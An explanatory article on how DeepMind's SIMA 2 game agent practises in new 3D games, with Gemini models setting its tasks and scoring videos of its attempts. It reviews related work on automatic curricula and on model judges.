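# How SIMA 2 practises in new 3D worlds on tasks and rewards supplied by Gemini

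## SIMA 2, its games and why they give no reward

SIMA 2 (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent) is an AI agent that plays three-dimensional video games according to a user's instructions. A user types something like "find a campfire", and the agent operates the keyboard and mouse to try to reach one. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built it around a version of Gemini, Google's foundation model (a large model trained on broad data and adaptable to many uses). The announcement, Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025), appeared in November 2025, and a technical report, *SIMA 2* (2025), followed in December.

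SIMA 2 can also keep learning in games that its developers never trained it on. One Gemini model sets the agent tasks, another scores videos of its attempts, and DeepMind trains the agent on the scored attempts, so nobody has to demonstrate how to play the new game. The scores provide the reward that this kind of learning needs, because open-world games supply none for most of the things a player might be asked to do.

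### From SIMA 1 to SIMA 2

The first SIMA dates from March 2024. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) describes the project's aim as building a single agent that follows free-form instructions across many 3D environments, both research simulations and commercial games. Google DeepMind (2024) stressed that the aim was not to achieve high scores. SIMA 1 learned about 600 short skills, such as "turn left" and "climb the ladder".

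SIMA 1's language component was its weak part. The developers used a pretrained vision system but trained the part that processed instructions from scratch on annotated gameplay, so its vocabulary was limited to the words in the annotations. SIMA 1 took instructions and images as input and produced only key presses and mouse movements, not text.

SIMA 2 is built around Gemini. Vision, language and action now share one stream of tokens, the small units the model reads and writes, and the agent inherits much of what Gemini learned elsewhere. When told to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it writes a line of internal reasoning that identifies the red house, then walks there. It follows instructions in French or Mandarin, although all its gameplay training was in English. A user can also sketch a tree on the screenshot and ask for one.

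On tasks in the games used for training, SIMA 2 roughly doubled SIMA 1's success rate. DeepMind also tested both agents in held-out environments, meaning games or worlds absent from their earlier training. In one of these, Minecraft, the test used 50 kinds of task from *MineDojo* (2022), a suite of Minecraft challenges for artificial agents. SIMA 1 completed two kinds, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider, while SIMA 2 had some success on 26. The tasks are hard for human newcomers too. People with general gaming experience who had never played Minecraft succeeded about 19% of the time on their first attempts at a subset of 16. SIMA 2 therefore starts a new game with some competence and a lot of room to improve, which is roughly when practice helps.

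### What goes in and what comes out

DeepMind restricted SIMA 2 to what a human player has. Its input is ordinary high-definition (720p) colour video. The latest frame is periodically added to a history that also contains the user's earlier instructions and the agent's earlier reasoning and replies. The history is short because a long one would slow the agent down.

SIMA 2 writes text in a fixed format, and a conventional program parses it into commands for the keyboard and mouse. These commands can press any of 96 keys, click the mouse, or move it in discrete steps relative to its current position. The model writes several commands at a time. The same output can include dialogue for the user or internal reasoning, and the model determines at each step which of these to produce.

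The agent has no access to game state, the variables in the computer's memory that record where every object is, what the player carries and how much health remains. If SIMA 2 needs to know whether it has picked up some wood, it has to tell from the pixels. Julian Togelius, an associate professor at New York University, described playing in real time from visual input alone as "hard mode" in NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*.

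In October 2026, *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) reported that four agents running a newer Gemini had finished the game, killing its final dragon after 27 hours and 605 deaths. The agents got far beyond anything SIMA 2 did in Minecraft, but they used a different interface. They wrote 2,783 programs for Mineflayer, an open-source library through which code can control a Minecraft player. SIMA 2 uses a keyboard and mouse and needs no such library, so in principle its interface works for any game that a person can play on a screen.

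### Policy, trajectory, reward

A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to pick its next action from what it has seen. Here it is a neural network with adjustable weights $\theta$. Given the instruction $l$ and the recent history $h_t$ at step $t$, the network gives a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid l, h_t)$ over the action $a_t$. A *trajectory*, $\tau$, is the record of the instruction, video frames and actions in one attempt.

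There are two basic ways to train a policy, and SIMA 2's developers used both. In imitation, people play the game, and training adjusts $\theta$ to make their actions more probable in the situations where they took them. In *reinforcement learning*, the agent plays, something assigns each attempt a number called the *reward*, and training adjusts $\theta$ to raise the average reward:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau, l)\big].$$

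The average runs over instructions and over the trajectories that the policy produces. The simplest textbook method moves the weights in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau, l)\,\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid l, h_t)\Big].$$

The sum on the right is what imitation would use if the agent were copying its own actions, and the reward $R$ multiplies it. An attempt with a high reward pushes the policy strongly towards repeating what it did, and an attempt with zero reward has no effect. Practical methods usually subtract a baseline from the reward first, so that a below-average attempt pushes the policy away from what it did. Only $R$ carries information about what counts as good play, so if $R$ is wrong, the policy improves at the wrong thing, and without $R$ this method cannot train the policy.

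Researchers who study open-ended games leave the reward function out of their definitions. *Creative Agents* (2023), which is about building things in Minecraft, models the game as a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change states and a distribution over starting states. Where the usual formalism would add a reward function, it uses a free-form language instruction to specify what the agent should do.

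### Training before any self-improvement

SIMA 2 started from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast model in the Gemini family. Gemini Pro reasons better, but a game keeps running while the model computes its next action, and the *SIMA 2* report gives response time as the reason for choosing Flash-Lite.

DeepMind trained SIMA 2 on ten environments. Three are research simulations (Construction Lab, Playhouse and WorldLab). The other seven are commercial games used under licence: Goat Simulator 3, Hydroneer, No Man's Sky, Satisfactory, Space Engineers, Valheim and Wobbly Life.

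Most of the data came from people playing, and DeepMind collected most of that in two ways. Some participants played freely and afterwards described in writing what they had done. This produced natural play, but the descriptions did not cause the actions. Other participants worked in pairs. One, the "Setter", watched the screen and gave live instructions, and the other, the "Solver", carried them out. Here the instruction always came before the actions, as it will for the agent. The developers then cut most recordings into short spans, each with a single instruction and the frames and actions that belong to it.

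Recordings of human play do not include the player's thoughts, so the developers had Gemini Pro write internal reasoning and dialogue to match what was visible on screen at each moment. They did this for a relatively small number of good examples in which the player completes the task. They call the result "bridge" data because it connects language, which Gemini already handles, with the key presses it has yet to learn. Some of these examples include steps with no action, to train the agent to stand still once a task is finished.

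The developers mixed all this with ordinary non-game Gemini training data to keep the model from losing its general abilities. This partly worked, but after the full course of training, including reinforcement learning, the agent scored 8% lower than the original model on a coding benchmark, 15% lower on competition mathematics and nearly 20% lower on graduate-level science questions. The report describes these losses as modest, though the last one seems larger than that. They matter less for the self-improvement loop because separate Gemini models set the tasks and do the scoring.

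After imitation learning, DeepMind trained the agent with reinforcement learning. Each task consisted of a saved game state to start from, a written instruction, and a verification function, which is code that determines whether the agent succeeded. Most of the tasks came from contractors, whom DeepMind placed at random points in the games and asked what someone could do from there. DeepMind found more tasks by running verification functions over recordings of human play to locate moments when a player had achieved something, then pairing each moment with a game state from shortly before. It discarded tasks that a person could not finish within a time limit. The agent earned reward for completing a task or for correctly answering a question about the scene, and on some tasks DeepMind added rewards to make it follow instructions more closely.

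This stage covered only the training games. It did not include Minecraft or ASKA, a Viking survival game in which much of the later practice takes place.

### Did acting have to be trained?

DeepMind tested whether Gemini could manage simple game tasks without further training. After considerable work on prompts to get the models to output actions in the right format, it gave unadapted Gemini models the automatically checked tasks from the ten training environments. Flash-Lite succeeded on 3.2% of the tasks and Pro on 7.0%. The developers concluded that pretraining on language and images does not produce competent action in such worlds and that dedicated training is needed.

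Those were 2025 models, and the figures don't show whether they failed because they did not know how to act or because they were so slow that the scene had changed by the time their actions arrived. In *Gym-Anything-RT*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) separated these explanations using 100 small visual games that they could run live, slow down or pause. GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 OpenAI model, played them from screenshots with mouse and keyboard. It passed 9% of them live, 57% when they ran 64 times slower, and 75% when they paused while it chose each action. For the strongest current models, speed is the main obstacle in these minigames.

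This weakens but does not overturn the conclusion DeepMind drew in 2025. Pro was the slower of the two Gemini models but performed better, so lack of speed was probably not the only problem in SIMA 2's games. Newer models also have trouble with the basics in other games. In *GameBoyWorlds* (2026), a set of tasks in Game Boy games, the best unadapted model averaged 49.3%, and the models were better at using menus than at walking up to an object and interacting with it. An agent in a live 3D game still has to be quick as well as competent, and DeepMind achieved this by training a small model to act.

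### Two questions that open worlds leave open

Reinforcement learning had its early successes in games where the task was to play and the rules supplied the reward. An Atari game displays a score, and a chess game ends in a win, a loss or a draw.

Games like Valheim and No Man's Sky have nothing comparable. A player can chop wood, build a house, tame an animal or go and look at the sea, and the software does not rank these activities. The *SIMA 2* report names two questions that the field had largely avoided until recently: which task the agent should pursue, and how to determine its progress on that task. In the notation above, somebody has to supply both $l$ and $R$.

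For the training games, contractors proposed the tasks, and developers relied on checks to tell whether the agent had completed them. DeepMind's own evaluations show how difficult these checks are. In research simulations and the Minecraft suite, code can read the game state directly and confirm, for example, that a cube is off the floor. Commercial games generally do not expose their state, so the developers wrote programs that read text off the screen, such as a pop-up announcing a new item, or that look at pixel colours and the agent's key presses. Someone has to write each program by hand, and it can detect only outcomes that show up in the text, pixels or key presses. For everything else, DeepMind paid people to watch the videos, with five raters per video because raters disagree. This work has to be repeated for each new game.

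Access to the game's internals does not always help. *MineDojo* had a Minecraft simulator that could be queried, but still found no practical automatic check for the task "Find Ocean". The goal is clear to a person, but the simulator holds no list of where the oceans are in a randomly generated world, and searching the terrain block by block would take too much computation. *MineDojo* instead took its reward from a learned model that compares the video with the text of the task.

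*OMNI* (2023) states that if the set of possible tasks is infinite, training needs a universal reward function, one that can judge whether any task has been completed. In *OMNI*, a foundation model proposes each task and writes the code that checks it, and the system learned tasks this way in a simulated kitchen. Such code needs data to read, so in a commercial game that provides only a picture, the check has to work from the picture.

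DeepMind uses Gemini to set the agent's tasks and score its attempts from what is on the screen. A Gemini model called the *task setter* uses the current view of the game to give the agent an instruction it can probably carry out from where it is. The agent's attempt produces a trajectory, and a separate Gemini model, the *reward model*, scores the video of that attempt from 0 to 100 against a written rubric. The scored trajectory goes into a store of *self-generated experience*, which is kept distinct in name from human demonstrations. DeepMind then trains the agent on that store and sends the new version back into the game to collect more. The same cycle can run in a commercial game such as ASKA or in an interactive world that DeepMind's Genie 3 model generates frame by frame.

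## How Gemini chooses tasks for the agent to practise

The practice cycle begins with an instruction, because the agent needs a task to succeed or fail at. The instruction has to suit the agent's current situation. For example, "Gather the berries" is a poor task for an agent in the middle of a lake.

The task setter is prompted to give achievable instructions. According to the *SIMA 2* report, it runs alongside the agent in a live game session and can change the task during play. If the agent has just picked up some sticks, the setter might next tell it to craft something from them. If the agent has wandered out of sight of the workshop, the setter can replace the workshop task with one that fits the new surroundings. The task setter does the job that the human "Setter" did when DeepMind recorded people playing in pairs.

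Developers steer the practice through the setter's prompt. If they ask for building tasks, the store of experience fills with videos of building, and the next version of the agent trains mostly on those. They can also give the setter the agent's latest evaluation results so that it sets more tasks for skills with low scores.

The report describes a related arrangement in which Gemini Pro guides SIMA 2 through a long job for a user. Every few steps, Gemini Pro receives the recent video and its own previous summary, which serves as its memory, then issues an instruction and writes a new summary. The report does not specify whether the task setter also keeps a summary, without which it would have trouble avoiding repeated tasks.

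### What DeepMind did with the setter, and what it left out

In ASKA, a Viking survival game, DeepMind first ran the practice cycle on a fixed list of tasks to test whether the agent could improve at them. It then added the task setter, with a prompt that favoured skills useful for progressing through the game: gathering resources, crafting, using menus and building.

ASKA's crafting menu looks very different from the menus in the training games, and SIMA 2 struggled with it at first. The Gemini task setter, which had access to the reward model's evaluations, focused on this weakness, and the agent eventually learned to use the menu. After this practice, the agent got much further into the game than its initial version.

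According to the report, the setter can also track how the agent is doing within a single episode and choose tasks that are interesting and likely to produce learning. No experiment in the report tests this, so it is best read as a design option.

The report omits several details that a builder would want: the setter's prompt, the version of Gemini behind it, the number of tasks it produced, and the share that turned out to be infeasible. It also has no comparison run in which the setter worked without the evaluation results. The crafting menu is therefore only weak evidence that the feedback helped, since repetition alone might have been enough. Numbers on these choices are available only for the older systems that the setter builds on.

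### Should people or a model write the tasks?

People, such as the contractors DeepMind used for the training games, are good at writing tasks that somebody wants done. But they have to write a new list for each new game, and a finished list does not change as the agent improves.

*Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a language model could invent sensible tasks instead. Its method, ELLM, ran in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. At each step, a program described the agent's surroundings in words. Codex, an OpenAI model, read the description and a list of verbs the agent could use, then suggested goals. The agent earned a reward for achieving each suggested goal, at most once per goal in an episode.

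The researchers wanted goals that were varied, followed common sense (chopping a tree rather than drinking one) and fitted the situation (chopping a tree only if one is in view). About 65% of Gemini's suggestions were sensible and achievable. Another 16% went against common sense, 14% did not fit the situation, and 5% were impossible under the game's rules, such as building a house.

The suggestions were good enough to help the agent, which unlocked about six of Crafter's achievements per episode. Agents that only sought out novelty unlocked fewer than three, and an agent given a perfect list of sensible goals unlocked nine. An impossible goal does little harm in this setup because the agent never collects a reward for it. Pointless goals do more harm because the agent can be rewarded for achieving them. Goals that violated common sense made up 16% of the suggestions but 32% of the goals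 that earned the agent a reward.

Gemini is far more capable than Codex and can process images of the screen directly, so its error rates are probably lower. But DeepMind chose ASKA partly because the game is recent, having entered early access only in June 2024. Gemini's training data presumably contains much less about ASKA than about Minecraft, which limits both Gemini, as task setter, and the agent.

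Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE)*, examined whether practice on generated tasks helps web-browsing agents with the tasks that people care about. A proposer model wrote tasks for each website, usually knowing only the site's name. The agent attempted them, another prompted model judged each attempt as a success or a failure, and the agent trained on the successes. The researchers then tested the agent on human-written tasks not used in training. On 13 real websites, the success rate of an agent with 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights) rose from 14.9% to 22.3%.

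The proposer was useful even when it was bad at the tasks itself. A small model called Qwen2VL-7B completed only 1.4% of the test tasks when it acted as the agent, but an agent trained with Qwen2VL-7B as both proposer and judge completed 21.7%. Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that it is easier to think of a task such as "add this product to the cart", and to recognise from a screenshot that it has been done, than to navigate the site and do it.

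The web results suggest that Gemini may still be able to choose suitable tasks for SIMA 2, even though it played DeepMind's games badly without gameplay training. The comparison is imperfect because everyone knows roughly what one can do on a shopping site, whereas Gemini may have to guess the rules of a new game.

Generated tasks therefore make sense for practice, where a developer needs thousands of them. Human-written tasks are safer for testing because they can include kinds of task that Gemini fails to propose.

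### How hard should a task be?

An agent learns little from a task that it always completes or always fails. A short calculation makes this precise.

Suppose the agent succeeds at a task with probability $p$, and each attempt earns a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The natural baseline to subtract is the average reward, $p$. A success then pushes the policy towards what it did with strength $1-p$, and a failure pushes it away with strength $p$. Successes occur with probability $p$ and failures with probability $1-p$, so the average size of the push is

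$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p).$$

Without the constant 2, this is a measure of a task's *learnability*, $p(1-p)$.

Take an agent in a survival game that builds a shelter in 5% of its attempts, lights a campfire in 50% and opens the map in 95%. The learnability scores are:

- shelter: $0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.0475$
- campfire: $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$
- map: $0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.0475$

If a setter picks tasks in proportion to these scores, the campfire gets about 72 of the next 100 attempts and the other two tasks get 14 each. Suppose this practice raises the success rate on the campfire to 95% and, because the skills overlap, on the shelter to 20%. The shelter's score rises to 0.16 and the campfire's falls to 0.0475. The shelter then gets about 63 of the next 100 attempts, without anyone having ranked the tasks by difficulty.

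The SIMA 2 report does not indicate that DeepMind computes such a score. DeepMind instructs the task setter in words to choose achievable tasks, and that criterion alone favours the map task over the shelter task.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used one language model both to write programming puzzles and to solve them, and trained it in both roles. The model attempted each proposed puzzle several times, and its reward for proposing the puzzle was 1 minus its success rate. If it solved the puzzle every time or failed every time, that reward was zero.

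| Success rate | $p(1-p)$ | Reward for proposing in *Absolute Zero* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The formula for this reward favours the hardest puzzles that the model solves at least once, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. A coding model with 7 billion parameters trained with this reward gained 10.2 points on their tests. But their checks were exact, because a Python interpreter ran every proposed program, discarded the ones that failed and verified every answer.

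A game has no such interpreter, so the same rule could backfire there. Suppose a task is impossible, but the reward model gives it false positives (failed attempts scored as successes) 5% of the time. The task then appears to have $p = 0.05$. The *Absolute Zero* rule would give it a reward of 0.95, close to the maximum, and a proposer trained on that rule would learn to produce more tasks like it. The measure $p(1-p)$ is safer because it gives the task only 0.0475. The report describes SIMA 2's task setter as a prompted model and mentions no training for it, so the setter apparently isn't rewarded for proposing such tasks.

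Learnability does not separate skill from luck. Hunting a deer in Valheim, one of SIMA 2's training games, depends partly on whether the deer bolts. If an agent has reached its limit and succeeds half the time, the task will keep scoring 0.25 even though the agent has nothing more to learn from it.

*OMNI* defines *learning progress* as the recent change in the agent's probability of success at a task. The system measures this by comparing two running averages of the success rate, one that reacts quickly and one that reacts slowly. If the fast average is 0.5 and the slow one is 0.3, the agent is improving and should practise the task more. If both are 0.5, the agent has stalled. The system uses the absolute difference, so the agent also gets more practice at tasks it is forgetting. *OMNI* also magnifies changes at low success rates, where a new skill first shows up.

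Tracking learning progress requires a lot of measurement. Both averages depend on repeated attempts at the same task, but a setter that makes up instructions on the spot may never give the same one twice. A developer would have to group instructions into skills, such as "using the crafting menu", and track those. DeepMind's feedback on weak skills is a coarse version of this idea. Unlike learning progress, however, it may lead the setter to keep assigning something the agent cannot learn, if the setter's only information is that the score is low.

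### Narrow or varied practice?

Many tasks of the right difficulty are still not worth practising. For example, an agent that can collect one piece of wood can learn to collect two, then three, and so on.

*OMNI* tested how much the choice of tasks matters in Crafter. The researchers mixed 15 worthwhile tasks with 90 boring ones, which were numerical repeats such as "collect N wood", and 1,023 that were far too hard for the agent. The agent learned only 3 of the worthwhile tasks when the system chose tasks at random, and 9 when it chose them by learning progress. A third method combined learning progress with judgements from GPT-3, a 2020 language model, about which tasks a person would find interesting to learn next, and cut the weight of the rest to a thousandth. With this method, the agent learned 14 of the 15 worthwhile tasks. It also learned more tasks overall, including boring ones,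 with a total of 82 compared with 55 for learning progress alone.

The test suits the method rather well because the researchers decided in advance which tasks counted as boring. They also tried combined tasks and reworded duplicates, with similar results. In a real game, it is less clear which tasks are boring. Chopping a fortieth tree is repetitive, for example, but it may be the fastest way to get a shelter.

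*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that generates tasks for simulated robots and keeps an archive of every task they have learned or failed. To propose a new task, a language model reads a few similar entries from the archive. A further check compares the proposal with the most similar archived tasks and discards it if it adds nothing new. The system also writes the code for each task's simulated world. In one run, the robots learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the check discarded 1.

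The system also used failures to set easier tasks. After a robot failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, later platform tasks left out the pushing. After another failed on terrain with obstacles, the system produced a version with fewer obstacles. SIMA 2's task setter has less freedom in a commercial game because it cannot remove obstacles such as rocks. It can only set a less demanding task, for example telling the agent to walk up to the workshop before telling it to open the workshop's menu.

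Faldor and colleagues measured variety by converting each task into a point on a two-dimensional map, dividing the map into cells and counting the cells that contained a task. Removing either the archive or the test for interest reduced the count. The researchers assumed in these runs that the robots would succeed at every task, so the result applies to the variety of the tasks proposed, not of the skills learned.

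DeepMind's prompt for ASKA was deliberately narrow by these standards, and the extra practice on the crafting menu was narrower still. I don't think this conflicts with the case for variety, because when the agent can't progress without a particular skill, drilling that skill gives it access to the rest of the game.

A more recent system, *EvoSkill* (2026), uses more information about each failure. A proposer model reads the full record of the agent's attempt together with the correct answer, then determines whether one of the agent's existing skills should have prevented the failure. If so, it proposes an edit to that skill, and otherwise it proposes a new one. *EvoSkill* edits and adds skills and does not set practice tasks, but a task setter could use the same distinction to choose between a new kind of task when a skill is missing and more tasks of the same kind when an existing skill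 is unreliable.

### Rules for rejecting tasks

A model that invents tasks will sometimes invent one that nobody wants the agent to attempt. This usually does little damage in a single-player game, but it may do more in an office full of people. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google DeepMind screened tasks for a fleet of mobile robots, each with one arm.

The researchers wrote a list of rules they call a robot constitution. Its foundational rules adapt Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. Safety rules discourage tasks that involve people, animals, sharp or fragile objects, or electrical equipment. Embodiment rules cover the robot's physical limits, such as the weight it can lift and its lack of a second arm. A person can also add a command for the robot to follow.

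The system applies the rules twice. First, one model describes the camera image and names five objects in it, and a language model uses this description and the rules to list possible tasks. The listed tasks do not always follow the rules, so the system then prompts a language model to check each one. This second prompt includes a short description of what each of the robot's control methods can do. For every task, the model must either assign a control method or give a reason for rejecting the task. In one example, the model rejected a task because it required two arms.

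The fleet collected 77,000 episodes in seven months. A task could pass the filter even if the robot could not do it. RT-2, a learned control model, succeeded in only 4.7% of its 936 episodes, so the researchers ran it less often. A written summary of what a policy can do cannot replace measuring its success rate. Ahn and colleagues also caution that prompting cannot guarantee safety, and they added conventional robot safety controls.

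A game developer could use the same second pass to reject instructions that would overwrite a saved game or require an item the player does not have. The SIMA 2 report does not describe such a filter for its generated tasks.

### How bad task-setting shows up

The agent's success rate on an **impossible task** stays at zero while its success rate on similar tasks rises, but a very hard task looks the same at first. If the agent's true success rate is 5%, eight attempts will all fail about 66% of the time ($0.95^8 \approx 0.66$), so a developer who drops tasks after eight failures will throw away most of the hard but learnable ones. Having a person try the task is slower but more reliable.

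Sometimes a sound task has a faulty check for success. When Zhou and colleagues had a model write code to verify each web task, the model often made up the success condition, such as reaching a web address that did not exist, and most of the tasks became impossible to learn.

**Trivial tasks** are harder to notice because they raise the agent's success rate. Suppose half of the setter's tasks are easy, with a 95% success rate, and half are moderate, with a 50% rate. The overall success rate is 72.5%. If the setter drifts to 90% easy tasks, the overall rate rises to 90.5% even though the agent has learned nothing. A fixed set of tasks can reveal this drift, because the score on it stays flat while the score on generated tasks rises, so it is worth keeping one even when the setter works well.

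When the range of tasks shrinks, the log fills with rewordings and small variations of the same few instructions. A developer can catch this early by counting occupied cells on a map of tasks, as in OMNI-EPIC. But counting existing tasks can't reveal one that the setter never proposes. In Du and colleagues' experiment, the language model never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, and they warn that such an omission can permanently keep an agent from learning a key skill. To find such gaps, a developer needs a separate list of skills, such as the game's technology tree.

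Finally, some tasks have **outcomes that do not show on the screen**. "Make sure the village has enough food for winter" is a reasonable task, but a video of the attempt may not show whether it succeeded. The usual sign of this problem is that the reward model gives very different scores to attempts that ended the same way, or that human raters disagree about the same video. "Go near the raw food silo", one of DeepMind's fixed tasks in ASKA, has a milder form of the problem, since people can disagree about what counts as near.

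One remedy is to have the setter specify what success would look like when it proposes the task. *OMNI* did this with code. In a commercial game, the setter could instead describe what should appear on the screen, such as an open menu with a particular title. The setter might describe something that never appears, as with the made-up web addresses, so a developer should check the description against a few successful human attempts.

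## How Gemini scores an attempt from video

An attempt in a commercial game leaves behind an instruction and a video, but no result. The reward model supplies one, its rubric score from 0 to 100, and DeepMind counts a score of 50 or more as a success. If $S(\tau, l)$ is the score of trajectory $\tau$ for instruction $l$, the success label is

$$\hat{y} = 1 \text{ if } S(\tau, l) \ge 50, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

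The hat marks $\hat{y}$ as an estimate of $y$, which is whether the agent actually did what the instruction asked. How useful the practice is depends on how often the two agree.

### What the rubric measures

According to the *SIMA 2* report, the rubric covers several aspects of performance, including task completion and *directedness*, which means avoiding unnecessary actions. If the instruction is to pick up some sticks, an agent that opens the map and circles a hut before picking them up should score lower than one that walks straight to them, even though both complete the task.

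DeepMind's hand-written tests have similar rules. Some tasks count as a success only if a message stays on the screen for several seconds, and others limit how many actions the agent may take after finishing. Both rules keep an agent from succeeding by clicking through every menu and happening to open the right one.

Combining completion and directedness in one number can make a failed attempt count as a success. The report does not include the prompt, so the weights are unknown, but suppose the rubric gives up to 60 points for completion, with partial credit, and up to 40 for directedness. An agent that gathers the berries after a long detour might get 60 + 5 = 65. An agent that walks straight to the bush, stops, and picks nothing might get 25 + 40 = 65, so both attempts would count as successes.

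Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *OSReward* when they built a test set of runs by agents using computers and phones. Their annotators first determined whether a run had succeeded, and rated its efficiency only if it had. A developer could structure a rubric for games the same way.

Models are also better at noticing some kinds of unnecessary action than others. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) is a collection of web-agent runs that experts labelled for success, repetitive loops and actions that risked unintended side effects, such as buying products nobody asked for. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested several models on 292 of these runs. Their F1 scores, which combine misses and false alarms, were 84–90% for loops but no more than about 35% for side effects. The models worked from text without screenshots, and few of the runs had side effects, so this is only indirect evidence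 about video. It suggests that Gemini would notice an agent walking in circles more reliably than one that used up the village's food while doing its task.

### Tuning the prompt to human preferences

DeepMind had people rate single recorded attempts as successes or failures, and compare pairs of attempts to decide which better carried out the instruction. The developers then adjusted the rubric's prompt so that the rubric's scores agreed with these comparisons on a small set of attempts.

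The report does not give the size of that set or the level of agreement. It also gives no error rate for the reward model on any other attempts, so readers cannot tell how often a score above 50 means the agent succeeded.

Preference pairs can't show whether 50 is the right threshold for success, because they only determine the order of the scores. Suppose people prefer attempt A to B and B to C, and only A succeeded. Scores of 90, 40 and 10 fit these preferences, and so do scores of 95, 70 and 55. But with a threshold of 50, the second set would wrongly count B and C as successes. Checking the threshold requires attempts that people have labelled as successes or failures. DeepMind had such labels, but the report doesn't describe using them for this purpose.

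Tuning on a small set also makes a prompt look better than it is. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts on 50 pairs, and each prompt would agree with people 80% of the time in the long run. If the prompts' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will agree with people on about 90% of those pairs by luck alone. The developer should therefore measure the chosen prompt again on labelled attempts not used to choose it.

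### Other ways to judge success

A developer who doesn't want to rely on a rubric score has several alternatives.

| Check | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Game state | Access to the game's variables, and code for each task | Commercial games rarely expose their variables |
| On-screen text and pixels | Code for each task | Detects only outcomes with a recognisable sign on the screen |
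| Human raters | Five people per video in DeepMind's tests | Too slow and costly for large-scale practice |
| Image–text similarity | A pretrained model that encodes images and text | Confuses similar instructions and rewards unfinished tasks |
| Pairwise preferences | Many comparisons by a model | Ranks attempts without showing which ones succeeded |
| Reward code written by a model | Variables for the code to read | Hard to use when the game provides only a picture |
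| Rubric score from video | A prompt and a model that can process video | Error rate unknown until somebody measures it |

Checks that read the game's state are usually the most accurate. *SWE-Game* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared them with judging from video on 100 games built by AI coding agents. People labelled 1,200 behaviours in these games as correct or defective, for example whether touching spikes hurts the player. Programs that ran the games and read their state had a *balanced accuracy* of 92.6%, while a model that watched video of the games reached 78.4%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct cases a judge accepts and the share of incorrect cases it rejects, so guessing gives 50%. *SWE-Game* tested whether the games worked, not whether a player had succeeded, but the comparison gives an idea of how much accuracy a judge loses when it has only the picture.

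Human judgement is flexible but slow. Sun and colleagues had three annotators label each computer-use run and sent disagreements to two senior reviewers. Including some rechecking, this took roughly 800 hours for 1,019 runs, or about 47 minutes each. Short game clips should take much less time to judge, but a practice cycle can produce far more of them.

Using several raters is worthwhile when their mistakes are independent. If each of five such raters is right 85% of the time, a majority vote is right about 97% of the time. But when a video is ambiguous, all five may make the same mistake.

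The three remaining alternatives in the table date mostly from 2023 and 2024, and the SIMA 2 report cites examples of each. For image–text similarity, it cites Baumli and colleagues' *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) and a 2024 paper by Rocamonde and colleagues. A vision-language model is one that handles both images and text. In this method, one part of the model turns the picture into a list of numbers $u$, another turns the instruction into a list $v$, and the reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

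$$r = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

This is fast enough to compute at every step of an attempt, but a high value means only that the picture and the words are related. A view of a campfire is related to "light the campfire" whether or not the fire is burning.

The report cites *RL-VLM-F* (2024) for pairwise preferences. In that method, a vision-language model compares images of the agent's behaviour, and the developers train a reward function on the model's choices. Comparing images is often easier than scoring them, but the resulting reward lacks a threshold, as DeepMind's preference pairs do. The report cites *Eureka* (2023) for reward code. There, a language model writes the reward function as a program. Like the checking code in *OMNI*, this program needs data that a game like ASKA does not provide.

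### How accurate are models as judges?

No published benchmark tests SIMA 2's reward model, but several recent ones test similar judges on fixed sets of recordings.

*PlaySuite*, a collection of more than 5,000 independent video games, is the closest in subject. Varghese, Vettoruzzo and colleagues (2026) had a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, watch recordings of agents playing. The model listed events with their times, such as a higher score or a new area, and a fixed rule converted the list into one of five levels of progress, from none to completed. A developer can check such a list against the video more easily than a bare score of 63.

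Six people rated 60 of the recordings. The model's rating was within one level of a person's in 90.4% of comparisons, and two people were within one level of each other in 93.0%. Agreement within one level is a lenient criterion, because two raters who picked levels at random would meet it 52% of the time. It also counts "substantial" and "completed" as agreement, although a success label depends on the difference between them.

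*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) provides a stricter test, using recordings of 2,197 attempts by robot arms from 14 public sources. It tested 13 models on judging whether each attempt had succeeded. Gemini 3 Flash, which is related to SIMA 2's reward model, did best, with an average balanced accuracy of 77%. It did well when success meant that an object had visibly moved, scoring 90% on one such set. On assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether a peg is fully in its hole, it scored 60%, and no model scored higher.

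By this measure, Gemini should be better at judging "go to the campfire" than "attach the beam to the wall". Success can be easier to judge in games than in robot videos, because designers often add a sound, a message or an animation to show that something has worked. But games also have menus and invented objects that a model may never have seen.

When the models in *FailBench* made mistakes, they tended to pass failed attempts. Navasardyan and colleagues found cases where one of them, Gemma-4-31B, flagged a doubtful detail in its reasoning and passed the attempt anyway. One such passage ended, "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No." More reasoning did not seem to help, since the model wrote longer reasoning for its wrong answers than for its right ones. A majority vote of the three best models raised balanced accuracy only from 76% to 78%. Cropping the video to the part that determined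 the outcome raised Gemini's average by about two points, and cropping might also help with small icons in a game.

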